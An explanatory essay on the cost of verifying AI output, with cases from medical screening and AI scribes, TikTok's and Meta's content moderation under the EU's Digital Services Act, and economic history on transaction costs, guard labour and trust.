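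Over time, doctors may lose some of the skill they need for checking AI. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients when AI marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4 percent without it. But in another study, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors began using AI routinely.

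Sánchez treats that fall as a signal, not proof, because it comes from a single before-and-after study in which other things could have changed, such as the mix of patients. If the fall is real, the hospital would pay the same for an hour of a doctor's attention but get a weaker check, and it would have a poorer fallback when the AI was unavailable. MASAI enrolled women for 20 months, so it can't show how well radiologists would read mammograms after a decade of AI support.

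Medical Economics (2026) reports on a British review that raises the concern that junior doctors who use AI scribes may never learn to reason about a case, since writing notes helps them learn this. The review also mentions anecdotes of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes.

### Validation, monitoring and approval

Hospitals also pay for checks beyond doctors' review of individual patients' drafts. One is local validation, which means testing a system on the hospital's own patients before relying on it. Sánchez cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

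Local validation can take little time. At Davis, the median time to enter a rating was 38 seconds, so 356 ratings would take less than four hours at that pace. This estimate doesn't account for reading the drafts, designing the survey, or the ratings that took much longer. Although the form was short, the physicians completed only 356 of the roughly 620 ratings the hospital requested.

Hospitals have to keep monitoring a scribe after deployment because the software company can change it without telling them. Wisconsin tracks how long practitioners spend on notes and how often they use the scribe, and investigates unexpected shifts. The trial team also had an AI model assess the quality of 7,966 notes, and professional coders reviewed the diagnosis codes in 6,110. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that, during preparations for the trial, a change to a note template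 cut coding accuracy from 79 to 35 percent. Accuracy recovered after the hospital redesigned the template and retrained users. The problem came from how the hospital had set up its notes, so testing the AI model alone might not have revealed it.

Afshar and Baumann don't give the cost of this monitoring, but we can estimate part of it. If a coder takes five minutes per note and costs $40 an hour, reviewing 6,110 notes costs about $20,000, or 10 cents for each of the 208,447 notes that Wisconsin's scribe has written. Paying the staff who build and run the monitoring would add to this. The health system has cut its spending on virtual scribes by $4.4 million, as the number of practitioners using them fell from 250 to 35. That is about $20,000 per practitioner, so the health system would still save money even if the monitoring were fairly expensive.

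Developers pay for the checking that regulatory approval requires, and presumably recover the cost through the price of the software. Transpara is cleared in both Europe and the United States, so part of Linköping's licence fee of €1.9 per mammogram may pay for past checking. Approval can also replace a human check. Sánchez describes an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing each result. In a trial of 900 people, it met the US regulator's targets by detecting 87.2 percent of cases and clearing 90.7 percent of people without the disease.

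### Why checking fell in each case

In breast screening, the people running the trial decided which readings to drop, then counted the cancers that screening missed. Second readers went from reading every mammogram to reading about a tenth of them. Anyone could read about the change in the programme's rules, and the programme could reverse it if interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, rose.

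In the simulation of patient messages, every reply still went through a physician, so on paper the rate of checking stayed at 100 percent. But the physicians scrutinized each draft less, or perhaps less well, without deciding to and seemingly without noticing.

Visit notes could belong with either. At Providence, a US health system, clinicians using an AI scribe at first spent less time on notes during the day but no less in the evening. A researcher there suspects that they were reviewing AI drafts after work, and says in Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* that this evening review shrank as they got used to the tool. She sees the drop as a benefit of fitting the scribe into the working day. It may be, but review time would also shrink if clinicians had stopped reading carefully. Repeating Biro's experiment with visit notes would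 help show which explanation is right.

### How large the verification share is

Lyth and colleagues' figures for breast screening are detailed enough to calculate the share of the cost that goes to checking, but it depends on who is checking whom. If the AI reads the mammogram and radiologists check its reading, all human reading counts as checking. If the AI checks the radiologists, the cost of its licence counts too. A stricter count would include only second readings by a human.

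| What counts as checking | Share of screening costs with double reading | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All human reading | 12% | 8% |
| All human reading and the AI licence | 12% | 12% |
| Second human readings only | 6% | 2% |

The shares are low because most of the money goes to taking mammograms and testing women who are called back. Counting only the cost of reading, the share for human reading with AI is 66 percent.

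For visit notes, we can only set rough limits on checking's share of the combined cost of the scribe and the physician's time. We assume that a physician costs $150 an hour and the scribe costs $1 per note, and we use the three minutes per AI-written note from the UCLA trial. If the physician spends all three minutes checking, the share is 88 percent. If checking takes one minute and corrections and additions take the other two, it is about 30 percent.

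Any estimate for replies to patients, even a range, would be guesswork. Saving 20 seconds, or 7 percent, implies that a reply takes nearly five minutes without a draft, but clinicians may spend much of that time reading the patient's message and looking up their records, which they have to do with or without AI.

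## Content moderation and the people who check automated decisions

Social media companies remove posts that break the law or their own rules, which is known as content moderation. Software now makes most of these decisions, and the European Union requires the largest platforms to publish figures about them. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, TikTok cut its human moderators from 42 to 20 per million EU users. It is much harder to tell whether more mistakes now get through.

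### From upload to appeal

According to TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023), automated tools examine a new video while only the uploader can see it. They remove the clearest violations and send doubtful cases to human moderators, who also look at videos that users report or that become popular. A user whose video is removed can appeal, and a moderator may reinstate it. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a user who still disagrees can take the case to an outside dispute body.

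The tools include classifiers, which score how likely a post is to break a rule. The company sets two thresholds. The software automatically removes posts that score above the higher one, and a person reviews those that score between the two. Suppose that out of a million posts, 8,000 score above the higher threshold and 4,000 fall between the two. If moderators remove half of those 4,000, 80 percent of all removals are automatic.

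The company then lowers the first threshold, and the software removes 2,500 of the doubtful posts without human review. Moderators would have kept 1,000 of these. They now review only 1,500 posts and remove 500. The automatic share of removals has risen to 95 percent and human review has fallen by more than 60 percent, but the classifier is no better and the software has removed 1,000 more legitimate posts.

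In law and medicine, people check what AI has written, but in content moderation AI checks what people have written, and other people check some of its decisions. Running the classifier therefore counts as producing decisions, and the verification tax is the work of reviewing them through appeals, repeat reviews and outside bodies. When people review doubtful cases, they are partly checking the classifier and partly making decisions it couldn't make. Staff figures don't separate the two, so they are only a rough guide to the tax.

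### Fewer moderators at TikTok

In April 2024, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024) reported more than 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide and more than $2 billion in safety spending for that year. That is about $50,000 per person if all of it went on staff. The total isn't broken down into software, moderators and other employees, so we can't calculate the share spent on verification.

The number of moderators covering the EU is more useful because TikTok has to report it regularly. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported a small rise to 6,354 in early 2024. By December it had fallen to 5,807, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Social Media Today (2026) gives 3,738 for the first half of 2026, 64 more than six months earlier but 41 percent below the early 2024 peak.

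| Period | EU moderators | Per million users | Removals per month | Removed automatically | Stated accuracy of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6,125 | – | 4.0 million | – | 94% |
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 | 44 | 4.3 million | – | 98.6% |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | 42 | 3.7 million | 80% (videos) | – |
| Second half of 2024 | 5,807 | 37 | 3.0 million | – | 99.1% |
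| First half of 2025 | – | – | 4.6 million | – | 99.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 20 | 18.7 million | 93.8% | 97.6% |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 20 | 17.3 million | 94.1% | – |

TikTok removed about 112 million items in late 2025, four times as many as in the half-year before, but Global Dating Insights notes that this total included comments for the first time. Comments could also explain the rise in automation, because the 80 percent reported for early 2024 in Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024) covers only videos. If TikTok removed 28 million items other than comments in late 2025, about as many as in the half-year before, and still automated 80 percent of those removals, automating 98 percent of comment removals would bring the overall automated share to 93.8 percent.

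A worldwide figure for videos alone suggests that automation has grown, but by less than the EU series implies. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, and that software took down 152.6 million of them, or 87 percent.

The work left for human moderators doesn't seem to have shrunk as fast as their number. People handled a fifth of the 22 million removals in early 2024, or 4.4 million, and 5.9 percent of the 104 million in early 2026, or 6.1 million. That is about 690 removals per moderator in the first period and 1,640 in the second. Comments take less time to judge than videos, and moderators also review posts that they leave up, so each moderator's workload may not have more than doubled. But TikTok could hardly have cut moderators just because they had fewer posts to remove.

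EU law doesn't prevent such cuts. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply about TikTok's staff, explains that the DSA doesn't specify how much a platform must spend on moderation. The DSA does require qualified staff to oversee the handling of complaints.

### What the EU reports contain

Platforms with at least 45 million EU users have to publish a moderation report every six months. The early reports were hard to compare, so the European Commission introduced a common template, described in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The first reports to use it came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. They give the number of removals, the number and outcome of appeals, and the number of moderators working in each language.

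They also have to give three measures of how well the automated systems work. Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules. Recall, as in legal document review, is the share of violations that the system catches. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are right. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms, including these five:

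| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Because few posts break the rules, Facebook's accuracy can round to 100 percent even though its systems miss nearly half of all violations. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million are violations. A system with Facebook's precision and recall removes 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly removes about 22 other posts. It misjudges about 502 posts in total, so its accuracy is 99.95 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for a system that never removes anything.

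YouTube's recall figure, taken literally, means its systems catch fewer than two violations in a thousand. YouTube probably calculated it differently from the other platforms, which would make comparing their recall meaningless.

Platforms are supposed to break these measures down by language, since a classifier that works in English may do badly in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country. The counts of moderators by language can't be added up to get a total, because a person who speaks three languages may appear three times. Meta lists all its moderators as proficient in English, and YouTube lists 6,024 without assigning them a language.

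The EU also keeps a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that its figures often differ from those in the reports. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database lists 169 million. For YouTube, excluding ads, the figures are 30 million and 0.17 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. The share of decisions attributed to software therefore depends on which source is used.

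Outsiders can't settle the matter by judging the posts, because the database doesn't contain them. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) add in *Trading nuance for scale?* that it doesn't record the language of each post either. The template includes the number of moderators but not their hours or cost, both of which are needed to estimate the verification tax.

### Estimating errors from appeals

Appeals seem to reveal mistakes with little effort from platforms, since the people who lost their posts do the searching. Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years and won 30 percent of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This doesn't mean that 30 percent of all moderation decisions were wrong.

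Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals and the platform reinstates 15,000 posts. Dividing the reinstated posts by all removals gives an error rate of 1.5 percent, and dividing them by appeals gives 30 percent. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, the true rate is

ε = R / (N × a)

where R is the number of reinstated posts, N is the number of removals and a is the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal. The platform knows R and N but not a.

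| Share of wrongly removed posts that authors appeal | Wrong removals | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 30,000 | 3% |
| 15% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 300,000 | 30% |

The first estimate is right only if every wronged author appeals, and the second only if wronged authors are no more likely to appeal than anyone else. Wronged authors probably do appeal more often, so the true figure should lie between the two estimates, which differ by a factor of twenty.

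The fewer people appeal, the better the platform looks on the first estimate. If the platform hides the appeal button and appeals fall by four-fifths, it might reinstate only 3,000 posts. Its apparent error rate would drop from 1.5 to 0.3 percent, although it makes as many mistakes as before. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, points out that willingness to appeal also varies between groups. A platform could therefore have its highest error rate among the groups least likely to appeal.

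TikTok's stated accuracy depends heavily on how it defines a correct removal. For September 2023, the company based the figure on appeals, counting a removal as correct if the user appealed and the video stayed down, and reported 94 percent. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for the following quarter counted decisions that were "upheld or maintained", and accuracy rose to 98.6 percent. Under the new wording, every removal that nobody appealed seems to count as correct. If so, the error rate could have fallen from 6 to 1.4 percent without any improvement in the software.

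Outside dispute bodies see an even more selective group of cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In some of these cases, the user won by default because the platform had failed to send the post.

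Reversals are still useful as a warning sign. Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's removals and other actions against nudity roughly doubled. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was taking down more legitimate posts.

### Judging a sample again

A more reliable method is to pick removals at random and have people judge them again, whether or not anyone appealed. Davy says that platforms already do this internally, and that independent experts asked Facebook to publish the results in 2019. Meta first gave a worldwide figure in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Over 90 percent of removals on Facebook and over 87 percent on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported the mistakes as less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction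 in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months.

Judging such a sample takes little time. If precision is about 90 percent, a sample of 3,500 removals will usually give an estimate accurate to within one percentage point. At a minute per removal, that takes about 58 hours. Judging a separate sample for each of the 24 EU languages would take about 1,400 hours, less than one person's working year.

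Recall takes more work to measure because the missed violations are scattered among legitimate posts. On Facebook, about 0.07 to 0.08 percent of views in the second quarter of 2026 were of posts that broke the rules on nudity. Reviewers would have to check roughly 130,000 randomly chosen views to find 100 of these.

The result also depends on the people who judge the sample. Instagram's nudity figure rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work, so users may have seen no more nudity than before.

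### Meta changes its rules

In January 2025, Meta reduced its checking by changing what it checked for. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that Meta ended its programme of paying outside fact-checkers, dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigrants, women and transgender people, and limited its automated systems to serious violations such as terrorism and drugs. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them.

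Meta explained that it wanted to allow more speech and that its systems removed too many legitimate posts. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed the admission that automated flagging causes mistakes, and hoped Meta would relax its rules for everyone, not only on contested topics in US politics. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that he was most worried about the company waiting for user reports before acting on bullying, harassment and self-harm. Waiting for reports shifts some of the checking to users, who have to see a post before they can report it.

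Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in early 2025, down from 730 million in the previous quarter, and that its action against hateful posts fell to the lowest level since 2018. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the US. A few months later, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it said it had cut them by more than 75 percent.

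Halving removals would halve the mistakes even at the same precision. Cutting mistakes by 75 percent would also require greater precision, unless removals in the US fell by 75 percent too. So Meta's decisions may well have become more precise, perhaps because it stopped automating the hardest kinds.

Missed violations are harder to compare. eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that the amount of rule-breaking content stayed largely the same for most problem areas, while Engadget reports rises in violent content and harassment on Facebook. Both count violations of the rules in force at the time, so a post that Meta would have removed in 2024 but now allows doesn't count as a miss, even if it upsets people just as much. To find out whether users were worse off, Meta would have to judge posts from before and after the change by the same rules.

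Meta narrowed the work of its classifiers because it thought they made too many mistakes, so in this case less checking was a sign of less trust in AI.

### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would move moderation to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors, while people would keep making the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts. In June, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that language models were already handling half of all requests for human review, and that Meta aimed to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to save billions of dollars to help pay for AI investments, which Meta denies.

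Meta's case rests on tests in which the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Employees gave the Guardian a different account, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They described "skeleton teams" with half to two-thirds of their former staff, and AI that misses nuance, particularly outside English.

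Both could be right. For example, the AI could make 20 percent fewer mistakes than people in the languages that account for nine-tenths of cases, and 50 percent more in the other languages. If people make mistakes equally often in every language, the AI would still make 13 percent fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). Publishing the test results by language would show whether something like this is happening.

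Meta's figures for wrongful removals don't show a decline in quality so far. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June, slightly up from the year before on Facebook and clearly up on Instagram. But *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites the group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group can count only the cases it hears about, so some of the rise may come from more people reporting to it. Still, a precision figure that counts each removal equally wouldn't reflect that losing an account is worse than losing a post.

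Meta has also begun using AI to measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. This makes large samples affordable, but if the measuring model has the same weaknesses as the moderating model, it will miss the same violations. The measured number of missed violations could then stay low even if the true number is high, unless people continue to review part of the sample.

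## What low-trust economies spent on checking

People had to check each other's goods, work and promises long before AI, and economists have tried to estimate what this costs a whole country. By the best-known estimate, the share of the US economy spent on making and enforcing exchanges doubled between 1870 and 1970. But the country also became far richer over that century, and more of its people did business with strangers, so the increase is weak evidence of a loss of trust.

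### The transaction sector

Someone who buys a house also spends money on a lawyer and an inspection, and time viewing other houses, none of which goes to the seller. Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, call these transaction costs and set out to measure them for the whole US economy. They could count only what people paid for on a market, so their estimate includes the lawyer's fee but not the time spent viewing houses.

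They counted the full cost of running shops, wholesalers, banks, insurers and estate agents, because these businesses exist mainly to bring buyers and sellers together. In other industries, they counted only the wages of people who buy, sell, keep records or supervise, such as clerks, managers and foremen. In government, they counted the wages of similar workers and all spending on activities such as defence, the police and general administration.

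| Share of US gross national product | 1870 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 16.1% | 18.2% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Transaction workers' wages in other private industries | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Government | 3.6% | 13.9% |
| Total | 26.1% | 54.7% |

The early figures are rough. Wallis and North had no solid data on government before 1900, so they assumed its share had stayed the same since 1870. They also put the private share in 1870 at about 18 percent in their text, but their tables add up to 22.5 percent.

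Little of the total is checking in the narrow sense, since it also includes shop assistants' wages and military spending. Spending on defence, foreign relations and veterans rose from 1.3 percent of national product in 1902 to 9.1 percent in 1970, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase in the whole transaction sector. A narrower measure is the share of the labour force working as accountants, foremen, inspectors, guards and police officers. By Wallis and North's counts, that share more than tripled, from 1.2 percent in 1900 to 4.1 percent in 1970, though foremen and accountants do more than checking.

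Wallis and North think the sector grew partly because people began to trade with strangers. A villager who buys from the same miller every year knows how good the flour is, and the miller wants to keep the customer. A family in a city buys from companies it knows nothing about, so it depends on middlemen, detailed contracts and courts. Factories with expensive machines also needed a steady flow of materials, which took clerks and managers to organise, and government imposed more rules on business. Wallis and North admit they can't prove this explanation. If it is right, the spending let people specialise, and the gains exceeded the cost.

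Some transaction costs are waste, however. Wallis and North give the example of a seller who paints a house to make its condition harder to judge. The buyer then has to spend more on inspecting it, and the house is no sounder.

In a comment published with Wallis and North's chapter, the economist Lance Davis shows that the trend in transaction workers depends on who counts as one. Under Wallis and North's definition, their share of the labour force rose from 15 percent in 1900 to 38 percent in 1970. When Davis added farmers, who are partly managers, and removed clerks, the share instead fell from 32 to 22 percent.

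Specialisation can also create an apparent increase in management. Suppose three farmers each spend a third of their time managing. If they merge their farms and one of them manages full time, the census counts one more manager, although the total time spent managing is unchanged.

Davis also describes a case in which paying more in transaction costs lowers the total cost of a sale. A firm makes two widgets for every one it sells, so that it always has enough in stock. Each widget costs $1 to make, so each sale costs $2. A wholesaler then offers to hold stock for many firms at 50 cents per sale, which lets the firm make only one widget per sale. Transaction costs rise from nothing to 50 cents, but the total cost falls from $2 to $1.50. Davis concludes that only the total matters, which is a good reason not to judge a checking budget on its own.

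### Guard labour

Much of the work in the transaction sector has nothing to do with distrust. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) tried to isolate the work of making people follow rules. They counted supervisors, police, private guards, court and prison staff, soldiers and people who make military equipment. More controversially, they also counted prisoners and the unemployed.

They include the unemployed because of how they think employers get people to work hard. An employer can't write effort into a contract that a court would enforce. Instead, she pays a worker more than he could expect elsewhere, watches him, and dismisses him if she catches him slacking. In a simplified version of their model, he works hard if

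p × (v − z) > d

where p is how much slacking raises his chance of dismissal, v is the value of keeping the job, z is what he can expect if he loses it, and d is what the extra effort costs him. Suppose the effort costs him the equivalent of $500 and the job is worth $20,000 more to him than the alternative. A one in 40 chance of dismissal is then enough to make slacking a bad bet. If he would lose only $1,000, the employer has to catch him half the time. High unemployment makes a lost job harder to replace, so it does some of the supervisor's work.

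By this measure, guard labour grew from 6.0 percent of the US labour force in 1890 to 26.1 percent in 2002. Supervisors account for about three-quarters of the increase, and much of that came between 1929 and 1948, when their share of the labour force rose from 1.4 to 9.8 percent. This rise may partly reflect a change in sources, since Bowles and Jayadev took the prewar figures from census categories and those for 1948 to 1989 from descriptions of job duties. They found that the two sources agree closely for later years. But the combined share of managers and foremen in Wallis and North's counts, which include business owners, rose only from 8.4 percent in 1930 to 10.3 percent in 1950.

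*The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) defines guard labour by occupation and finds that it rose from 19.5 percent of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. It is more common in areas where incomes are more unequal and fewer workers belong to unions. A rise in the share of supervisors lowered other workers' wages. This fits the model, in which an employer who watches workers more closely can pay them less for the same effort.

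The share of workers who supervise others varies widely between countries. In 2002, supervisors made up 4.4 percent of the labour force in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States. Differences in industry don't explain all such gaps. Even after adjusting for industry, manufacturers in Zambia had two and a half times as many supervisors per employee as those in Ghana.

Across eight rich countries, guard labour was much higher where incomes were more unequal, with a correlation of 0.91. Bowles and Jayadev suspect that people cost more to control when they think the rules are unfair, but they stress that these comparisons don't establish causes. They also point out that the figures miss unpaid checking. Americans may be more likely than the Swiss to call the police about a noisy party instead of calling the neighbour, and the figures include only the police work.

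The most serious criticism concerns supervisors. Econlib (2007) notes that they are the largest group in a category whose name suggests police and soldiers, yet North regards them as adding value. If bosses only took what workers produced, firms could profit by supervising less, and workers would do better on their own.

That is a good argument that supervision is useful, but Bowles and Jayadev agree that it is. In their model, each employer profits from supervision because it gets more work out of employees. They object that employers use too much of it. Higher pay also makes people work harder, and it only moves money from the employer to the worker, whereas supervision takes up the time of someone who could have been making something.

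### Checking by reputation

Some checking costs little because people do it in their ordinary letters. In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western Muslim lands, shipped goods all over the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo might have an agent sell his goods in Palermo. The agent could report a lower price than he got and keep the difference, and the merchant was too far away to see what had happened.

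*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that the merchants controlled their agents through a coalition. If an agent cheated one member, the others would refuse to hire him. Merchants who had lost nothing had a selfish reason to join in, because an agent with a bad name had less future business to lose and they would have had to pay him more to keep him honest.

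The evidence comes from letters and other papers left in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) describes the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Abūn complained that people repudiated him and that nobody in the region would go into business with him.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, deny that any of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. They point out that the merchants formed legal partnerships and took disputes to Jewish and Muslim courts, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In the published version, they accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, which helped enforce contracts informally. Greif replies that he never denied the use of courts. By his count, the studies his critics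 cite contain only four legal disputes over agents, all in Jewish courts.

Both sides therefore accept that the traders used courts and that reputation mattered to at least some of them. They disagree about how much each mattered. People didn't deposit their papers systematically, so counting the surviving cases can't give a precise answer.

Relying on reputation kept merchants from some partnerships with outsiders, because reputation worked best among people who heard the same news. In Greif's sample, only 2 percent of the Maghribis' agents were Muslims. In Genoa, where he thinks merchants relied more on the law, outsiders sent or carried at least 18 percent of the total that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The Maghribis considered trade with the Christian world the most profitable, yet they didn't take on Jewish traders in Italy as agents. Even if they had recorded what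 they spent on checking their agents, the records wouldn't have shown these missed partnerships.

### Distrust in countries and firms

Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer's *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (1997) compared economic growth in 29 market economies with surveys asking whether most people can be trusted. Countries where ten percentage points more people said yes grew about 0.8 percentage points faster each year. Over a decade, that would leave a country about 8 percent richer. The comparison can't show how much of the growth came from trust, because trust was also higher in countries with better-educated people and more equal incomes, and people may trust each other more when the economy is doing well.

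For *The Organization of Firms across Countries* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen collected data from almost 4,000 firms on how much say plant managers had over hiring, investment, production and sales. Firms with headquarters in high-trust regions left more of these decisions to the plants. Within multinational companies, headquarters also delegated more to plants in countries that people in the company's home country tended to trust. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects differences between companies.

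Delegation lets a productive firm grow, because the chief executive no longer has to make every decision. Suppose an owner trusts nobody else to approve orders and can approve 50 a week. Her firm may spend nothing on supervisors, but it can't fill more than 50 orders a week.

Distrust can also lead to more official checks. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan and colleagues found that governments regulate more in countries where people trust each other less. People in those countries want more regulation even when they know officials are corrupt. In the paper's model, regulation discourages people from becoming more trusting, so two otherwise similar countries can settle at very different levels of trust and regulation. A country may therefore keep a large inspection system for decades without becoming more trustworthy.

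Official inspection can also be weaker than it looks. In 1987, the Soviet Union introduced a system called state acceptance, in which inspectors who didn't work for the factory could reject its goods. Rejected goods didn't count towards the factory's production target. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign*, the system covered 1,500 enterprises and production associations. Industrial output was only 0.6 percent higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, but in the second quarter it was 2.4 percent higher, and rejections had dropped dramatically.

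The CIA also saw better goods in shops and factories, so some of the improvement was probably real. But enterprises still had trouble meeting their targets for both quantity and quality, which gave managers a reason to press inspectors to be more lenient. Leniency would also have produced fewer rejections and more recorded output. If a factory makes 100 tractors and inspectors reject five instead of 15, recorded output rises from 85 to 95, or by 12 percent, even if the tractors are as bad as before.

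### Trades that never happen

As Edwards and Ogilvie observe, people who don't trust each other may forgo a trade that would benefit both. An example shows why spending on checks is a poor guide to this loss. Suppose there are 100 possible trades, whose value to the people involved is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Nobody will trade without a check, so a trade happens only if it is worth more than the check costs.

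| Cost of a check | Trades made | Spending on checks | Value of trades not made | Net gain from trades made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | $1,600 | $3,200 | $200 |
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| $20 | 80 | $1,600 | $200 | $3,200 |

People spend $1,600 on checks whether a check costs $80 or $20, but they are 16 times better off when it costs $20. As checks get cheaper, total spending on them first rises, because people make more trades, and then falls. Lost trades are the largest cost of distrust only when a check costs more than about $67. So distrust doesn't always do most of its damage by preventing trade, but it probably does where it is severe.

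In American trucking, spending on checks rose and people could rely on each other more. Bowles and Jayadev describe a study by Baker and Hubbard of what happened when companies put trip recorders in their trucks in the 1980s. Until then, a company couldn't easily tell how fast its drivers went. Drivers liked to go faster than was good for the truck, and the company paid for the fuel and wear. Drivers who owned their trucks bore these costs themselves, which gave them an advantage on the routes where speeding mattered most. With recorders, employed drivers slowed down and so became more reliable, but only while the recorder was running. This new spending on checks let companies profitably hire drivers for work that used to go to owner-drivers, and they took business from them.

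The evidence is weaker for the United States as a whole. Wallis and North show that transaction spending grew along with trade among strangers, but nobody surveyed Americans about trust in 1870. Their figures are consistent with the country becoming more trustworthy as it spent more, but can't establish that it did.

Distrust can also push people into worse trades. After the Civil War, merchants in the American South lent to poor farmers with little to offer as security. A merchant couldn't enforce a farmer's promise to repay, but he could check that the farmer had planted cotton before lending him money, and he could seize the crop later. Merchants therefore insisted on cotton, although food crops would have earned the farmers substantially more. Checking a field took a merchant very little time, but the farmer lost income every year by growing cotton.

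### Machines have no job to lose

Much the same is true of spending on AI checks. If AI becomes more reliable or cheaper to check, firms will use it for more work, and their total spending on checks can rise. A task that a firm withholds from AI because it doesn't trust the result is missing from the checking budget, just as a trade that never happens is.

The guard labour model is much less useful for AI. An employee who wants to keep his job takes care even over work that nobody will check, because he doesn't know which work that is. An AI system has no wages to lose and no worse job to fall back on, so v − z in the model is zero and the threat of dismissal has no effect, however often people check. Inspecting one answer in 40 can catch a mistake in that answer, but it doesn't deter mistakes in the other 39. Developers can use what the inspection finds to retrain the system, but that improves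 only a later version. The guard labour model still applies to the people who check AI output, since they can lose their jobs for approving bad work.

Reputation partly applies to AI, because a company that sells an AI system can lose customers. News of a failure may be more useful than it was among the Maghribis. Copies of the same AI model share the same weaknesses, so one customer's bad experience is a warning to the rest, whereas an agent's cheating in Palermo revealed little about a different agent in Tunis. But Abūn remained the same person, while an AI product keeps its name even when the company replaces the model behind it, so the product's reputation may belong to an earlier system.

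## How much checking a deployer should pay for

An AI system doesn't work harder because it expects to be checked, so the value of checking its output comes only from the errors caught and what people learn from them. This lets us work out how much checking a firm should buy. A firm that minimises its own costs may stop checking because its AI has become very good, but it may also stop because someone else pays for the mistakes, or never start because the AI is too bad to use.

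### Deming's rule for inspection

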